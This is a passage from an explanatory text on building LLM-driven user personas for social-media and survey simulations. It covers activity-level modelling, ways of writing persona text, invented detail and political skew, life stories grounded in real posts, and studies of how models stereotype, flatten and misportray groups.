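When a simulated user has no real account behind it, the researcher has to make up an activity level. In their largest experiment, Yang and colleagues gave each of 196 core users a 0.1 chance of getting a turn at each step, and each of a million ordinary users a 0.01 chance. Over 60 steps, a core user gets six turns on average and an ordinary user gets 0.6. About 55 per cent of ordinary users (0.99^60) never get a turn.

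Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Boundary and Persona Dynamic Shape A Better Social Media Agent*, drew each user's activity from a Pareto distribution, a standard long-tailed model, with the shape parameter *α* set to 2. The share of users whose activity is at least *k* times the minimum is then 1/*k*², so one user in 100 is at least ten times as active as the least active user. A language model uses the drawn value and the persona to write a weekly plan, such as browsing from 8 to 9 every evening, posting on Tuesdays and Saturdays, and liking 60 per cent of posts. The simulator converts the percentages into action counts that the agent must follow.

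In a large population, the most active 1 per cent of a Pareto distribution with *α* = 2 account for 10 per cent of all activity. To reach the 30.4 per cent that Tomašević and colleagues found on Voat, *α* would have to be about 1.35. Zhou and colleagues chose 2 by tuning, and their simulation was not a copy of Voat, but the comparison shows that activity can become much more concentrated with a small change in *α*, a number few readers would question. The plan adds uncertainty because the model that writes it may turn a value of 50 into a schedule only slightly busier than one for 5.

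Tomašević and colleagues gave each agent a budget of one to ten actions per round, drawn from a Zipf distribution, with the probability of a budget *k* proportional to 1/*k*^2.5. About 76 per cent of agents get one action and only one in 420 gets ten. They ran 30 simulations of the forum and compared them with 30 real periods of the same length. The simulated forum had about as many users and threads as the real one, but its most active 1 per cent of users started only 5.1 per cent of the threads, compared with 30.4 per cent in the real forum.

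A simulation can match a platform's total activity and still lack the handful of people who dominate it, who may matter most in a study of how rumours spread. One reason is the cap on the budget. The largest budget is ten times the smallest, but in the ten-account sample the busiest account wrote 900 posts and another wrote one. Agents also use most of their actions to read, which the simulator offers them far more often than posting, so even a budget of ten produces few threads.

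Some questions are better studied with equally active agents. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined how agents react to longer feeds and to being told what other users usually do. They gave each of the 558 agents a 1 per cent chance of a turn at each step, so that differences in activity could not be mistaken for effects of the feed.

| Method | Simulator | Source of the differences between users | Main weakness |
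|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly probability | OASIS, replays of real posts | Each user's own posts | Exaggerates activity in quiet hours |
| Two flat rates | OASIS, million agents | Core or ordinary user | No differences within either group |
| Pareto draw | Zhou and colleagues | Chance, then a model's plan | The plan may flatten the tail |
| Zipf budget | Tomašević and colleagues | Chance, up to ten actions | Too few dominant users |
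| Constant rate | Peng and colleagues | None | Cannot represent unequal participation |

For personas made from real accounts, the observed posting rate is better than a random draw because it is more accurate and keeps each account's activity matched to what it posts about. If the account with 900 posts belongs to a campaigner, a random draw could give that activity level to Sam, whose posts about Leeds United would then fill the simulated platform.

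### When more activity changes an agent's taste

A tier in the persona can also affect behaviour it was not meant to control. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, using Agent4Rec and SimUSER, a later simulator of the same kind. They took low-activity agents and changed only the activity trait to high, leaving their tastes the same. Each agent saw up to five pages, with four films or music albums per page. In the main test, the 20 items were the 10 that a recommender system had ranked highest for that user, followed by the 10 it had ranked lowest, so a sensible user would lose interest around the third page.

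The table gives Agent4Rec's results for films. The researchers changed one trait at a time. Satisfaction is the agent's rating of the recommender, from 1 to 10.

| Trait raised from low to high | Pages viewed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 1.00 → 3.10 | 3.18 → 7.44 |
| Conformity | 1.36 → 1.32 | 3.74 → 3.86 |
| Diversity | 1.10 → 1.08 | 3.34 → 3.50 |

An activity trait should make agents view more pages, but it should not make them more satisfied when the recommendations have not improved. When the researchers made the list much worse, with nine bad items for every good one, highly active agents still gave it a satisfaction score of 6.51, about twice the 3.18 that inactive agents gave the better list. A company comparing two recommenders could therefore pick the worse one just because it was tested on more "active" personas. Active agents also chose items less similar to their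 stated tastes than inactive agents did on the same page.

Kim and colleagues argue that the agents lower their standards in order to keep browsing. SimUSER's results suggest another cause as well. Its high-activity agents viewed only about half a page more than its low-activity agents (4.97 pages against 4.44), which can hardly explain why their satisfaction was so much higher (7.12 against 4.85). A model prompted with "highly active" may simply write as an enthusiast would.

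By contrast, real users who had rated more films on MovieLens gave lower ratings on average, with a rank correlation of −0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was much weaker for albums on Amazon, at −0.07. Kim and colleagues infer that active users are stricter, but these users might instead have watched the best films first and then moved on to worse ones. Neither explanation shows what would happen if one person became more active. Still, the data don't support making agents like everything more because they browse more.

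The proposed remedy gives each agent a standard for judging a page. The program finds the five categories the user chose most often in the past. It then calculates how many of these categories the items in each session belonged to on average, and combines the sessions into one figure, giving recent ones more weight. This figure is the user's standard. The program calculates the same average for the current page and divides it by the standard. Suppose a film fan's past choices average 1.5 favourite categories per film and the current page averages 0.9. The ratio is 0.6, which is under the 0.7 cut-off for films, so the prompt labels the page "below" standard. The agent must leave after two such pages in a row, however active it is. Even an inactive agent stays for one more page after seeing a page above the standard.

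With this method, active agents viewed fewer bad pages and their satisfaction rose less. GPT-4o rated how human the behaviour looked on a scale of 1 to 5. The method raised the rating for Agent4Rec on films from 3.57 to 4.15 but barely changed the rating for SimUSER on albums (4.05 to 4.06). The researchers also used the agents' choices to retrain a recommender and tested it on real users' data. For highly active Agent4Rec agents choosing films, the accuracy score was almost the same with the method (0.2950) as without it (0.2945), so viewing fewer bad pages did not always produce more useful data.

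None of these studies ran the same test on a social platform, but it would be easy to do. A researcher could show Sam's agent the same feed twice, first with "not active" in the persona and then with "highly active", and compare which posts it likes. If only the highly active version likes posts about cryptocurrency, the tier has changed her interests as well as her habits.

### Readers who never post

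The account with no posts in the ten-account sample may belong to someone who reads for two hours every evening or to someone who stopped logging in years ago. The post count is zero in either case, but the label "not active" describes only the second person. The accurate entry for how much this user reads is "unknown", as it is for an unstated age.

Most samples exclude people who never post. Minimum post counts remove them, and Peng and colleagues included only users who had posted, reposted or quoted something on the topic being studied. HiSim has a role called viewer, but everyone in its sample had tweeted about the event. Its viewers are therefore people who post little, and they may differ from people who never post.

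Simulated users can read without posting, but the researcher has to guess how often they do. On the simulated Voat forum, reading had a weight of 40 per cent when the program chose which actions to offer an agent, against 6 per cent for commenting and 0.5 per cent for writing a new post. Tomašević and colleagues say their data do not record reading, so they could match the posting weights to real behaviour but had to guess the reading weight. Sam's schedule has the same gap. Her record shows 38 posts but not how often she opened the app that month, and the figure of one post in five turns came from the agent's behaviour, not hers.

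A study of how far a rumour visibly spreads can leave out people who only read, because they add nothing to the count of reposts. A study of how many people come to believe the rumour needs to include them, since they may be most of its audience. Researchers could estimate a realistic reading rate from viewing records donated by volunteers. Without those records, they can rerun the simulation with half and with double the assumed rate and check whether the conclusion changes.

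### Followers and influence

A follower count includes automated accounts, accounts that have since been abandoned, and people who scroll past everything the user writes. A union official with 900 followers and a dozen reposts per message has more effect on a conversation than an account with 50,000 followers and one repost per message.

In HiSim, Mou and colleagues are inconsistent about influence. They define it as the quality and popularity of what a user writes, but they use follower count to measure it for personas and retweets received to choose their 100 most influential users. One of those 100 could therefore be described in their persona as "not influential". Retweets are closer to the stated definition, although they too depend on what the platform's feed showed people. A reasonable measure for a tier is the median number of reposts per message in the weeks before the simulated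 event, because one viral post barely changes it.

Describing an agent as influential can change how it writes, perhaps making it sound more confident, but the follower network and the feed determine who sees its posts. Simulators differ on whether a larger follower count raises or lowers the score of an author's posts. When OASIS recommends posts from accounts that a user does not follow, it multiplies a post's score by 1 if the author has fewer than 1,000 followers, as Sam does, and by 2 if the author has a million. Zhou and colleagues use a feed that divides the score by the square root of the author's follower count, so a post by an author with 100 followers scores ten times as high as one by an author with 10,000 if both get the same likes, reposts and comments.

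A large following makes an author easier to find in the first feed and harder to find in the second, whatever the persona contains. Sam's 240 followers therefore belong in the network data, where they determine which agents receive her posts. Her persona needs an influence tier only if the researcher has reason to think knowing her audience is small affects how she writes.

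## Writing the profile text

Sam Ortiz's record now holds the attributes she stated, the counts from her account and several entries marked "unknown". Researchers have four ways to turn a record like this into the text that the agent reads.

A *template* is a fixed set of sentences with gaps that a program fills from the record. A *summary* is a paragraph that a language model writes from the record and some posts. A *life story* is a longer autobiography, also written by the model, with a childhood and turning points. The researcher can also put the *raw posts* in the agent's prompt instead of writing a profile.

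| Form | Keeps | Loses | May invent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Every recorded value, in the same wording for everyone | The user's voice, and anything without a field | Nothing | Almost none |
| Summary | Main interests and manner | Dates, exact wording, sometimes whole fields | Temperament, motives, politics | One model call per user |
| Life story | A connected picture of one person | Rare topics, and details from long histories | Childhood, family, turning points | One call that reads the whole history, then a longer prompt |
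| Raw posts | Wording, dates, contradictions | Posts that do not fit in the prompt | Nothing in the text, but the agent has to guess at every turn | A long prompt at every turn |

An agent with raw posts in its prompt rereads them every round, so the amount of text it reads grows with the length of the simulation. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write life stories from the posts of users of Bluesky, a platform similar to X. The average user had written about 235 posts of 15 words each, or 3,560 words, and the average story had 311 words. Over 14 rounds, the number HiSim runs, an agent with all the posts in its prompt would read about 49,800 words. An agent with the story would read about 4,350, plus the 3,560 that the model read once to write it.

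Stories also hold more information than raw posts of the same length. Rahimzadeh and colleagues trained a small model to predict from two users' texts whether one followed the other. Its accuracy was 8.3 per cent higher with stories than with raw posts cut to the same length. But that length, 311 words, fits only about 20 of a user's 235 posts, whereas the model that wrote the story had all of them. The result supports condensing a long history, but it doesn't show that a story is better than the complete posts. Sam's 38 posts would come to about 570 words, so there is little need to condense them.

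### What simulator builders ask the model to write

For HiSim, Mou and colleagues give GPT-3.5 each user's name, gender, political leaning, activity level, influence level, communication role, account type, bio and a selection of tweets, and ask for a summary of the relevant details. They tell the model that it "can deduce the preferences and personality" from the bio and tweets, but should avoid repeating "the observation". These instructions steer the model away from the user's own words, which are the safest material, and towards guesses about character.

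In the #MeToo activist's persona, for example, the phrases from the standard role descriptions would appear in much the same form for other users with those roles. The persona omits the user's gender, although gender is one of the nine items. Its last sentence lists topics of retweets, including one about hiring someone called Mary to score a film. That topic has no obvious connection to #MeToo, but it is in the agent's input in every round.

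Yang and colleagues give the model a user's name, username, bio, account creation date, follower and following counts, and earlier posts. They ask for a short character description that includes "inferred personality traits" and a summary of the user's Twitter activity. Because they collected posts from only a few hours on each of three days, the model may have to infer a personality from two or three messages. The prompt has no option for answering that the posts contain too little information.

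Yang and colleagues use a different prompt for their million-agent simulation. The model receives an age, a gender, a personality type, a profession and some topics, and writes a name, a bio and a persona with "a fictional background story". Invention does less harm here because there is no real user to misrepresent, but the model can still put private attributes in the public bio. In the sample data for OASIS, the bio of a user called cindy_infp begins with "INFP", a personality-type code. The generator apparently copied a trait meant for the persona into text that other agents can see.

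The prompt in *PolicySim* has four headings: the user's likely identity, main areas of focus, posting style and interaction behaviour. The model receives profile data and at most 20 tweets. Posting style is useful because it covers slang, emojis and sentiment, which HiSim's list leaves out. "Likely identity" is riskier because the model has to name a social or professional role even if the tweets don't reveal one. Interaction behaviour depends on ratios, such as original posts to retweets. A program could calculate these exactly from a full history, but a model can only estimate them from 20 tweets.

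*Learning to Make Friends* (Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu, 2025) leaves age, sex, race and education out of its profiles because many platforms don't show them. The profiles keep a role, a description, a stance on the topic and a communication style, all inferred from what the user wrote. The model is therefore not asked for the traits that posts give the least evidence about, though it could still include them in the open-ended description.

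Hu and colleagues put tighter limits on the writing. They ask for evidence from the posts and have a language model score each persona from 1 to 10 on faithfulness to the posts, coverage of the user's main traits, conciseness (at most 100 words), relevance and overall quality. They keep a persona only if its overall score is above 8 and every other score is above 7, which removes about 30 per cent.

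However, the cited evidence may not be in the user's own words. Before writing any personas, Hu and colleagues had a model rewrite every post to remove web addresses, formatting and text in other languages. A program that checks quotations against the original posts could reject one copied correctly from a rewritten post. If it checks against the rewritten posts instead, it could accept words the user never wrote. Researchers who clean posts this way should keep the originals and check quotations against them.

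### Sam Ortiz in three versions

Suppose the simulation is set in June 2024, just after the 30 days in Sam's record. Of her 38 posts, 22 are about Leeds United, nine about work and seven about other things. None mentions politics. One of the work posts reads "Third night on. My feet have handed in their notice."

In the three versions below, the words in brackets give the origin of each piece of text. The researcher would delete them before giving the persona to the agent. A template might produce this:

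> You are Sam Ortiz, a woman (stated) aged 41 (stated). Your occupation is ICU nurse (stated). You are moderately active on social media (counted). Your bio is "ICU nurse. Mum of a 6 year old. Leeds United till I die. Views mine." (stated)

The profile is accurate but contains little about how Sam writes or what she writes about most. Her football club appears only because the template copies the bio. A template with a field for politics would also print "Your political leaning is unknown", which is an odd thing to tell someone about themselves. The program should leave out the line for any field that is empty.

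Asked for a vivid description, a model might return this:

> You are Sam Ortiz, a dedicated (invented) ICU nurse (stated) and loving (invented) mum of a six-year-old (stated). You are warm and resilient (invented), and you use humour to get through hard shifts (inferred). You are passionate about Leeds United (stated), whom you have followed since childhood (invented). You lean left (inferred) and believe that nurses deserve better pay (invented). You post often (counted).

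Seven of the eleven marked pieces go beyond the record. They are easy to believe, and some may be true. Sam may well be warm, but no post supports it, and one joke about sore feet is weak evidence of how she copes with her job. The lines about politics and pay matter most because they give the agent a side to take if a post about a nurses' strike appears in the feed.

For a summary limited to evidence, the researcher could give the model these instructions:

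```
Write a persona of at most 100 words from the record and posts below.
Support every statement with a quotation or a count.
Do not infer politics, personality, ethnicity or home town.
If nothing supports a requested attribute, return NULL for it.
```

NULL is a programmer's term for an empty value, and gives the model an alternative to guessing. The result might be:

> You are Sam Ortiz, an ICU nurse (stated) in your early forties (stated) with a six-year-old child (stated). You support Leeds United (stated). Of your last 38 posts, 22 were about Leeds United, nine were about work and none were about politics (counted). One of them read "Third night on. My feet have handed in their notice." (quoted)

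This version is shorter than the free summary and conveys more about Sam. It shows how she jokes instead of giving the agent a label such as "resilient" to act out. The line about politics describes what she posts rather than what she believes. An agent with this persona may still take a side on the strike because of the model's own assumptions about nurses, but nothing in the persona calls for it. The counts still involve some judgement, since somebody had to decide which posts were about work.

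### How the skew grows with invented detail

The free summary of Sam resembles the most detailed personas in the election study by Li and colleagues. They started with each person's age, sex, race and state, and compared four levels of model-written detail, with 1,000 people for each American state.

| Level | What the model adds | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Census only | Nothing | None |
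| Objective table | Education, occupation, income, ancestry and similar facts | Pick from fixed values |
| Subjective table | The same kinds of facts, plus personality scores, quirks, religion, ideology and party | Fill in open fields briefly and objectively |
| Free description | Whatever it likes | Be "detailed, diverse, and vivid" |

For the free description, the model started again from the census data instead of extending the table. This gave it more freedom than at the previous level, but not necessarily more facts. The prompt also required enough specifics to make the persona "feel real and three-dimensional". Four census entries don't contain that much detail, so a model given this instruction has to invent some.

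Li and colleagues found that the simulated electorate drifted left for 2016 and 2020 as well as for 2024, even though the earlier results were probably in the models' training data. The drift also appeared when each model answered as personas written by the other models, so it did not depend on the same model writing the personas and voting. Rewording the voting prompt in several ways to encourage neutrality made no substantial difference.

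The skew also appeared outside elections. Li and colleagues wrote 20 questions about climate, consumer choices, education, entertainment and technology. As personas gained model-written detail, more of them chose a more expensive but greener car over a cheaper one, a liberal arts degree over one in science or engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The researchers had no human answers to these questions, so they could show that opinions shifted but not which level of detail was most accurate. They then used 500 questions from American opinion surveys, which real people had answered. The level of detail affected accuracy much more on some topics than on others.

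A researcher could delete ideology and party from the subjective tables and rerun the election to find out how much of the drift comes from invented party labels rather than cheerful prose.

### Life stories grounded in real posts

Rahimzadeh and colleagues also wanted detailed personas, but they took the detail from real posts. They began with English-language Bluesky users who had written between 100 and 1,000 posts in two years. With fewer than 100 posts, the model wrote very short stories or invented material, and more than 1,000 would not fit in its prompt. These filters left about 170 million posts by 650,000 users, and the team randomly sampled about 3,000 of those users.

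They removed usernames, links, email addresses and phone numbers, and left out replies and reposts. The 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 then wrote a first-person story from each user's remaining posts. Leaving out replies removes much of the evidence of how people argue, which matters if the agent will mostly reply to others.

Stories written from real posts still contain errors. One user had posted about ordering from an art page *if* some Christmas money arrived, but in the story the money has arrived and the user has placed the order. In an early version of their study, Rahimzadeh and colleagues used a prompt with a sample answer that began "Growing up in a small town...". They had a model write three stories about the same user, one from all the posts, one from half of them and one from the most recent tenth. Two of the stories begin in a small town and the third in "a small, bustling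 city". The small town may well have come from the sample answer rather than the user's posts.

Those three stories also become less specific as the history grows. The story from the latest tenth of the history mentions a second-hand tarot deck and a cat, while the one from the full history mentions loneliness in a new city and a love of arts and crafts. Across the dataset, stories based on longer histories named fewer people, places and organisations. The early version capped each story at 400 tokens (roughly 300 words), so more history had to fit into the same space. A researcher who needs concrete detail can select posts relevant to the simulated topic instead of asking for a story of the person's whole life.

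### How well the stories matched survey answers

The main comparison was with Anthology, a 2024 collection of life stories that a language model wrote without using any real person's record. Llama 3 70B, a model more than twice the size of Gemma, wrote the original stories. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also produced a version of Anthology with Gemma and added a set of short personas written by people to the comparison.

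They tested the personas on two surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The questions from the 2018 survey concerned genetically modified food, additives and other food risks, and those from 2021 concerned artificial intelligence. The procedure had three steps:

1. A model read each story and answered questions about the character's age, gender, education, income and ethnicity, 40 times each. The share of each answer served as its probability.
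2. A program matched every real respondent with the persona most likely to share all five traits. Several respondents could share one persona.
3. A model answered the survey in the character of the matched personas, and the team compared the distribution of its answers with the real one.

Many of the matches were loose. The program scored each match by multiplying the five probabilities. In the early version of the study, the average score was 0.07 for one survey and 0.09 for the other, roughly the product of five probabilities of about 0.6. The stories evidently left considerable doubt about who their characters were.

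The table shows how far the simulated answers were from the real ones, measured by earth mover's distance. This is the average distance answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Zero means the distributions are identical. Each figure for the personas is an average over nine pairings of models, one to answer the demographic questions and one to answer the survey.

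| Personas | Model that wrote them | Food survey | AI survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthology | Llama 3 70B | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| Synthia | Gemma 3 27B | 0.351 | 0.382 |
| Synthia | Phi-4-mini (4B) | 0.381 | 0.408 |
| Human respondents compared with one another | None | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Synthia with Gemma closed about 15 per cent of the gap between Anthology and the human figure on the AI survey, and about 1 per cent on the food survey. It was closer than Anthology to the real answers in 12 of the 18 individual comparisons, further away in five and level in one. Eight of those 12 came from the AI survey, so the advantage may depend on the subject.

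These figures compare stories by different writers. Comparing the two sets that Gemma wrote better isolates the effect of real posts. Rahimzadeh and colleagues made this comparison with a single answering model. Synthia was much closer on the AI survey (0.338 against 0.486) but slightly further away on the food survey (0.362 against 0.341). On both surveys, Synthia came closer to the correlations between real people's answers to different questions.

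Real posts also made the stories more coherent. A language-model judge found contradictions in 63 per cent of the original Anthology stories, 18 per cent of Synthia's and 4 per cent of the personas written by people. The human-written personas average only 33 words, which leaves little room for contradiction. Synthia had the fewest contradictions per 100 words, at 0.07, against 0.14 for the human-written personas and 0.25 for Anthology. The judge agreed with human annotators only 69 per cent of the time, so the large difference between Synthia and Anthology is more trustworthy than the exact figures. A coherent story can still include invented details, such as a childhood in a small town.

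### Why detail helped in one study and hurt in the other

The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues found that invented detail was worse than almost none, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that detail from real posts was somewhat better than invented detail. Neither study tested whether detail from real posts is better than almost none, because the Synthia study has no personas containing only demographics. Synthia's stories could therefore be better than Anthology's and still worse than demographics alone.

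Real posts probably reduce the skew. A model given only a census entry fills in the rest with likeable traits, and it does so in the same way across thousands of personas. A user's posts contain complaints, dull hobbies and unpopular opinions that the model would seldom generate from a census entry. Li and colleagues found hardship missing from their free descriptions, but the Bluesky user with the Christmas money had also written about painful job rejections, and these went into the story.

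Other differences between the studies could explain part of the contrast. A vote depends heavily on party, so one invented affiliation can decide a persona's vote, whereas views on food additives follow party less closely. The answering models differed too. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used base models, which are not trained as assistants, because earlier work had found them better at imitating survey answers. Li and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions, which may respond more strongly to a cheerful or progressive description.

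To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could recruit account owners who agree to answer a survey and build four personas for each: one with stated attributes only, one that adds invented detail, one that adds the same invented detail in flat language, and one that adds detail quoted from the owner's posts instead. One model would answer the survey as each persona, and the researcher would compare its answers with the owner's. If tone causes the skew, the flat version should remove much of it, but if the invented facts cause it, only the quoted version should help.

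### Working rules

Until someone runs that experiment, the safest course is to write only what the record supports and to keep the evidence beside each claim. For Sam, the restricted file might contain these rows:

| Line in the persona | Origin | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICU nurse | Stated | "ICU nurse" in the bio | Bio collected 31 May 2024 |
| In her early forties | Stated | "41 today" | Posted 3 May 2024 |
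| 22 of 38 posts about Leeds United | Counted | IDs of the 22 posts | 2–31 May 2024 |
| No line on party | Unknown | None | Not applicable |

A program can confirm that each quotation appears in the original posts, but a person still has to check that it supports the claim. The post about Christmas money would pass the automatic check even though it doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

When the evidence for a trait is weak, the researcher should usually omit it. Hedging in the persona, as in the "likely Asian, possibly Chinese" user described by Hu and colleagues, helps little. An agent can't be Asian with a probability of 70 per cent, and it may simply act as if the trait were certain. If the simulation needs an uncertain trait, and the platform and the law allow its use, the researcher can vary it across runs, so that a trait with a probability of 70 per cent appears in seven runs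 out of ten. The spread of the results then shows how much they depend on the guess. The effect can be large, since a single statement sometimes changes what an agent does.

Numbers and examples describe habits better than adjectives. "Passionate about football" could describe someone who posts about it once a month, so it is more precise to say that 22 of the user's 38 posts are about football. An agent may repeat whatever its prompt contains and so exaggerate the user's traits. It helps to choose example posts on several subjects, in roughly the proportions found in the user's posts overall.

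Finally, the researcher should store the exact prompt, the model's full version name, its settings, the posts it read and the text it returned. Changing only the model that writes the profiles can change the results. With stories from the smaller Phi-4-mini, Synthia lost about half of its advantage over Anthology on the AI survey and fell behind on the food survey. Mou and colleagues name their model as GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613, which identifies one release, while Yang and colleagues write only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", a name that has covered several releases. Providers also withdraw old models, and the same simulation can then be run again only with the saved personas.

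## How personas stereotype groups and exaggerate individuals

Sam Ortiz's finished persona does not contain the word "Hispanic", because nothing in her record supports it. A simulator that requires an ethnicity for every user might have kept that guess. One wrong or needless group label can distort an agent in four ways:

- *Stereotyping* gives a person traits because of a group label, without evidence about that person.
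- *Flattening* makes simulated members of a group differ less from one another than real members do.
- *Misportrayal* produces answers closer to what outsiders say about a group than to what its members say.
- *Exaggeration* shows a user's traits more strongly than the user's own record does.

Suppose the label had stayed in, and a post in the feed announces that the hospital canteen will close at night.

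| Fault | What Sam's agent might do | What a researcher needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Replies that her abuela would never let a night shift go hungry, although Sam has never mentioned a grandmother or used a word of Spanish | Sam's own posts |
| Flattening | Replies in nearly the same words as 40 other agents labelled Hispanic | Replies from many real Hispanic users |
| Misportrayal | Describes being Hispanic as a daily struggle between two cultures, as an outsider might imagine it | Answers from Hispanic people, and from others speaking for them |
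| Exaggeration | Mentions her heritage in nine replies out of ten | A count of how often Sam mentions it, which is never in 38 posts |

The last fault can occur even if the guess is right. Sam may have a Spanish grandfather and never post about him.

The faults can also occur separately. If all 41 agents reply "That's a shame", they are flattened but not stereotyped. A stereotype also doesn't have to be hostile. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which people called children with Down syndrome friendly, affectionate and cheerful. A persona built on those words excludes children who are shy or bad-tempered. The phrase "warm and resilient" in the free summary of Sam stereotypes nurses in the same way.

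### Testing for caricature without human answers

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed an early test that needs no human data. It calls a simulated comment a caricature if the group's supposed traits crowd out the subject under discussion. To test how a model plays a nurse commenting on parking charges, a researcher has it write three sets of 100 comments: as a nurse on parking charges, as "a person" on parking charges, and as a nurse on no particular subject. The test then has two stages.

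First, a classifier tries to distinguish the nurse's comments on parking from the person's. If it can't, the persona has made no difference and there is no caricature. Otherwise, a program finds the words that separate the nurse's general comments from the person's comments on parking. It uses them to define a scale that runs from the topic to the persona, and measures where each set of comments falls:

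exaggeration = (target − no persona) ÷ (no topic − no persona)

If the person's comments average 0.1 on the scale, the nurse's general comments 0.5 and her comments on parking 0.4, the score is (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.75. A score of 0 means that the nurse writes about parking as anyone would, and a score of 1 means that she writes about it just as she writes in general.

Cheng and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4 with 15 personas. On a simulated forum, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores, and the personas of men and women had some of the lowest. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, and caricature fell as the team made a health topic more specific over five levels of detail. An agent that replies to a particular post should therefore produce less caricature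 than one told to write about anything, although the study did not test agents reading a feed.

The test misses some stereotypes. GPT-4's "woman" persona was the only one to write an enthusiastic review of a new vacuum cleaner, yet personas of women scored low. The test also compares the model only with itself. If real nurses do bring up night shifts whenever they discuss parking, a nurse persona that does the same may score high and still be accurate.

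### Comparing models with members and outsiders

Detecting misportrayal requires answers from members of a group and from people outside it who are asked to speak for it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, collected both kinds from 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender together, age, and disability. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, instructing the models to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America.

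Each source gave 100 free-text answers. One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. Others asked for political opinions or for a judgement, such as whether a message was offensive.

To compare the answers, Wang and colleagues first deleted explicit identity words such as "woman". They then turned each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each answer from a model, they found the closest answer by a member and the closest by an outsider, and used a statistical test to determine which group was nearer on average. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, some based on shared words and some on answers reduced to a five-point scale.

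The table counts the comparisons in which a model was significantly closer to outsiders. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions.

| Identity | Life in America (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
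| Generation Z | Not a majority | 27 |
| Woman | Not a majority | 26 |

On the judgement tasks, the models showed no such tendency. The 24 comparisons reuse the same answers, so they are not independent. A model's answers can also be closer to outsiders' than to members' without resembling either. Still, some answers were clearly the wrong kind of response. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

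Wang and colleagues trace the fault to the training text. People rarely state their group when they write, so a model has few ways to learn which opinions came from members of that group. Text that names a group is often written by people outside it. They suggest this explains the result for white people, who seldom mention being white. If so, adding "white" to a persona whose user never mentions it would make the agent less like that user, even if the label were correct.

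Flattening was more widespread. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. Across 100 answers, the two GPT models typically used only three of the five points on the scale. When playing non-binary people, the models often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, whereas one real participant described using both "he" and "they".

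The team tried to increase the variety by raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers still had a narrower range of meaning than the human ones.

### Whether newer models have the same faults

Wang and colleagues ran their models in the summer of 2023. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models against real answers to an American survey and a survey of 63 countries. Each model received a respondent's demographic profile and one question. The team then measured how much of the variation in the answers was due to group membership:

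explained share = variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Political views explained about 10 per cent of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5 per cent and up to 67 per cent. These are extreme cases. The median excess over the real figure for each model and prompt was between 3 and 14 percentage points, excluding one run in which most of the output was unusable. Larger models did no better, and Sonnet 4.6 usually overstated the effect of group membership more than the small Llama did.

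This can also result from flattening within groups, although Chen and colleagues present it as the opposite of flattening, by which they mean erasing the differences between groups. Suppose two equally large groups average 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, so the variance between them is 1. If the variance within each group is 9, group membership explains 1 ÷ 10, or 10 per cent, of the total variance. If a model reproduces both averages but reduces the variance within each group to 0.5, membership explains 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67 per cent, although the groups are no further apart.

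In Chen and colleagues' data, the models also widened the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. A campaign that used these answers to find the group most in favour of a policy would have picked the wrong group in at least half the cases.

This is partly due to the prompts. Two people with the same age, education and party disagree for reasons that a demographic profile leaves out, and a model that sees only the profile has no basis for making them differ. Personas made from real posts include some of those reasons, but they may still be too similar. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that simulated members of a group remained more alike than real ones even when the model received information about each individual's behaviour. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated "twins"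 of people varied less than the people did on 154 of 164 outcomes.

Other recent results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that agents representing groups with very different real opinions were often very similar. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), stating a persona's age, gender or student status made little difference to the answers.

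*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) suggests how both patterns can occur. It tested eight models, mostly open ones of modest size, and their writing reflected a persona's gender and country but not its age or social class. The models that followed their personas most closely also made personalities differ far more than they do among people. A model can therefore give one label too much weight and another none. Sam's agent might bring "Hispanic" into every reply but write the same way at 41 as at 21.

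None of this shows whether newer models still misportray groups in Wang and colleagues' sense. Chen and colleagues, for example, could not test this because they did not ask outsiders to speak for a group.

### How the wording of a persona changes the stereotype

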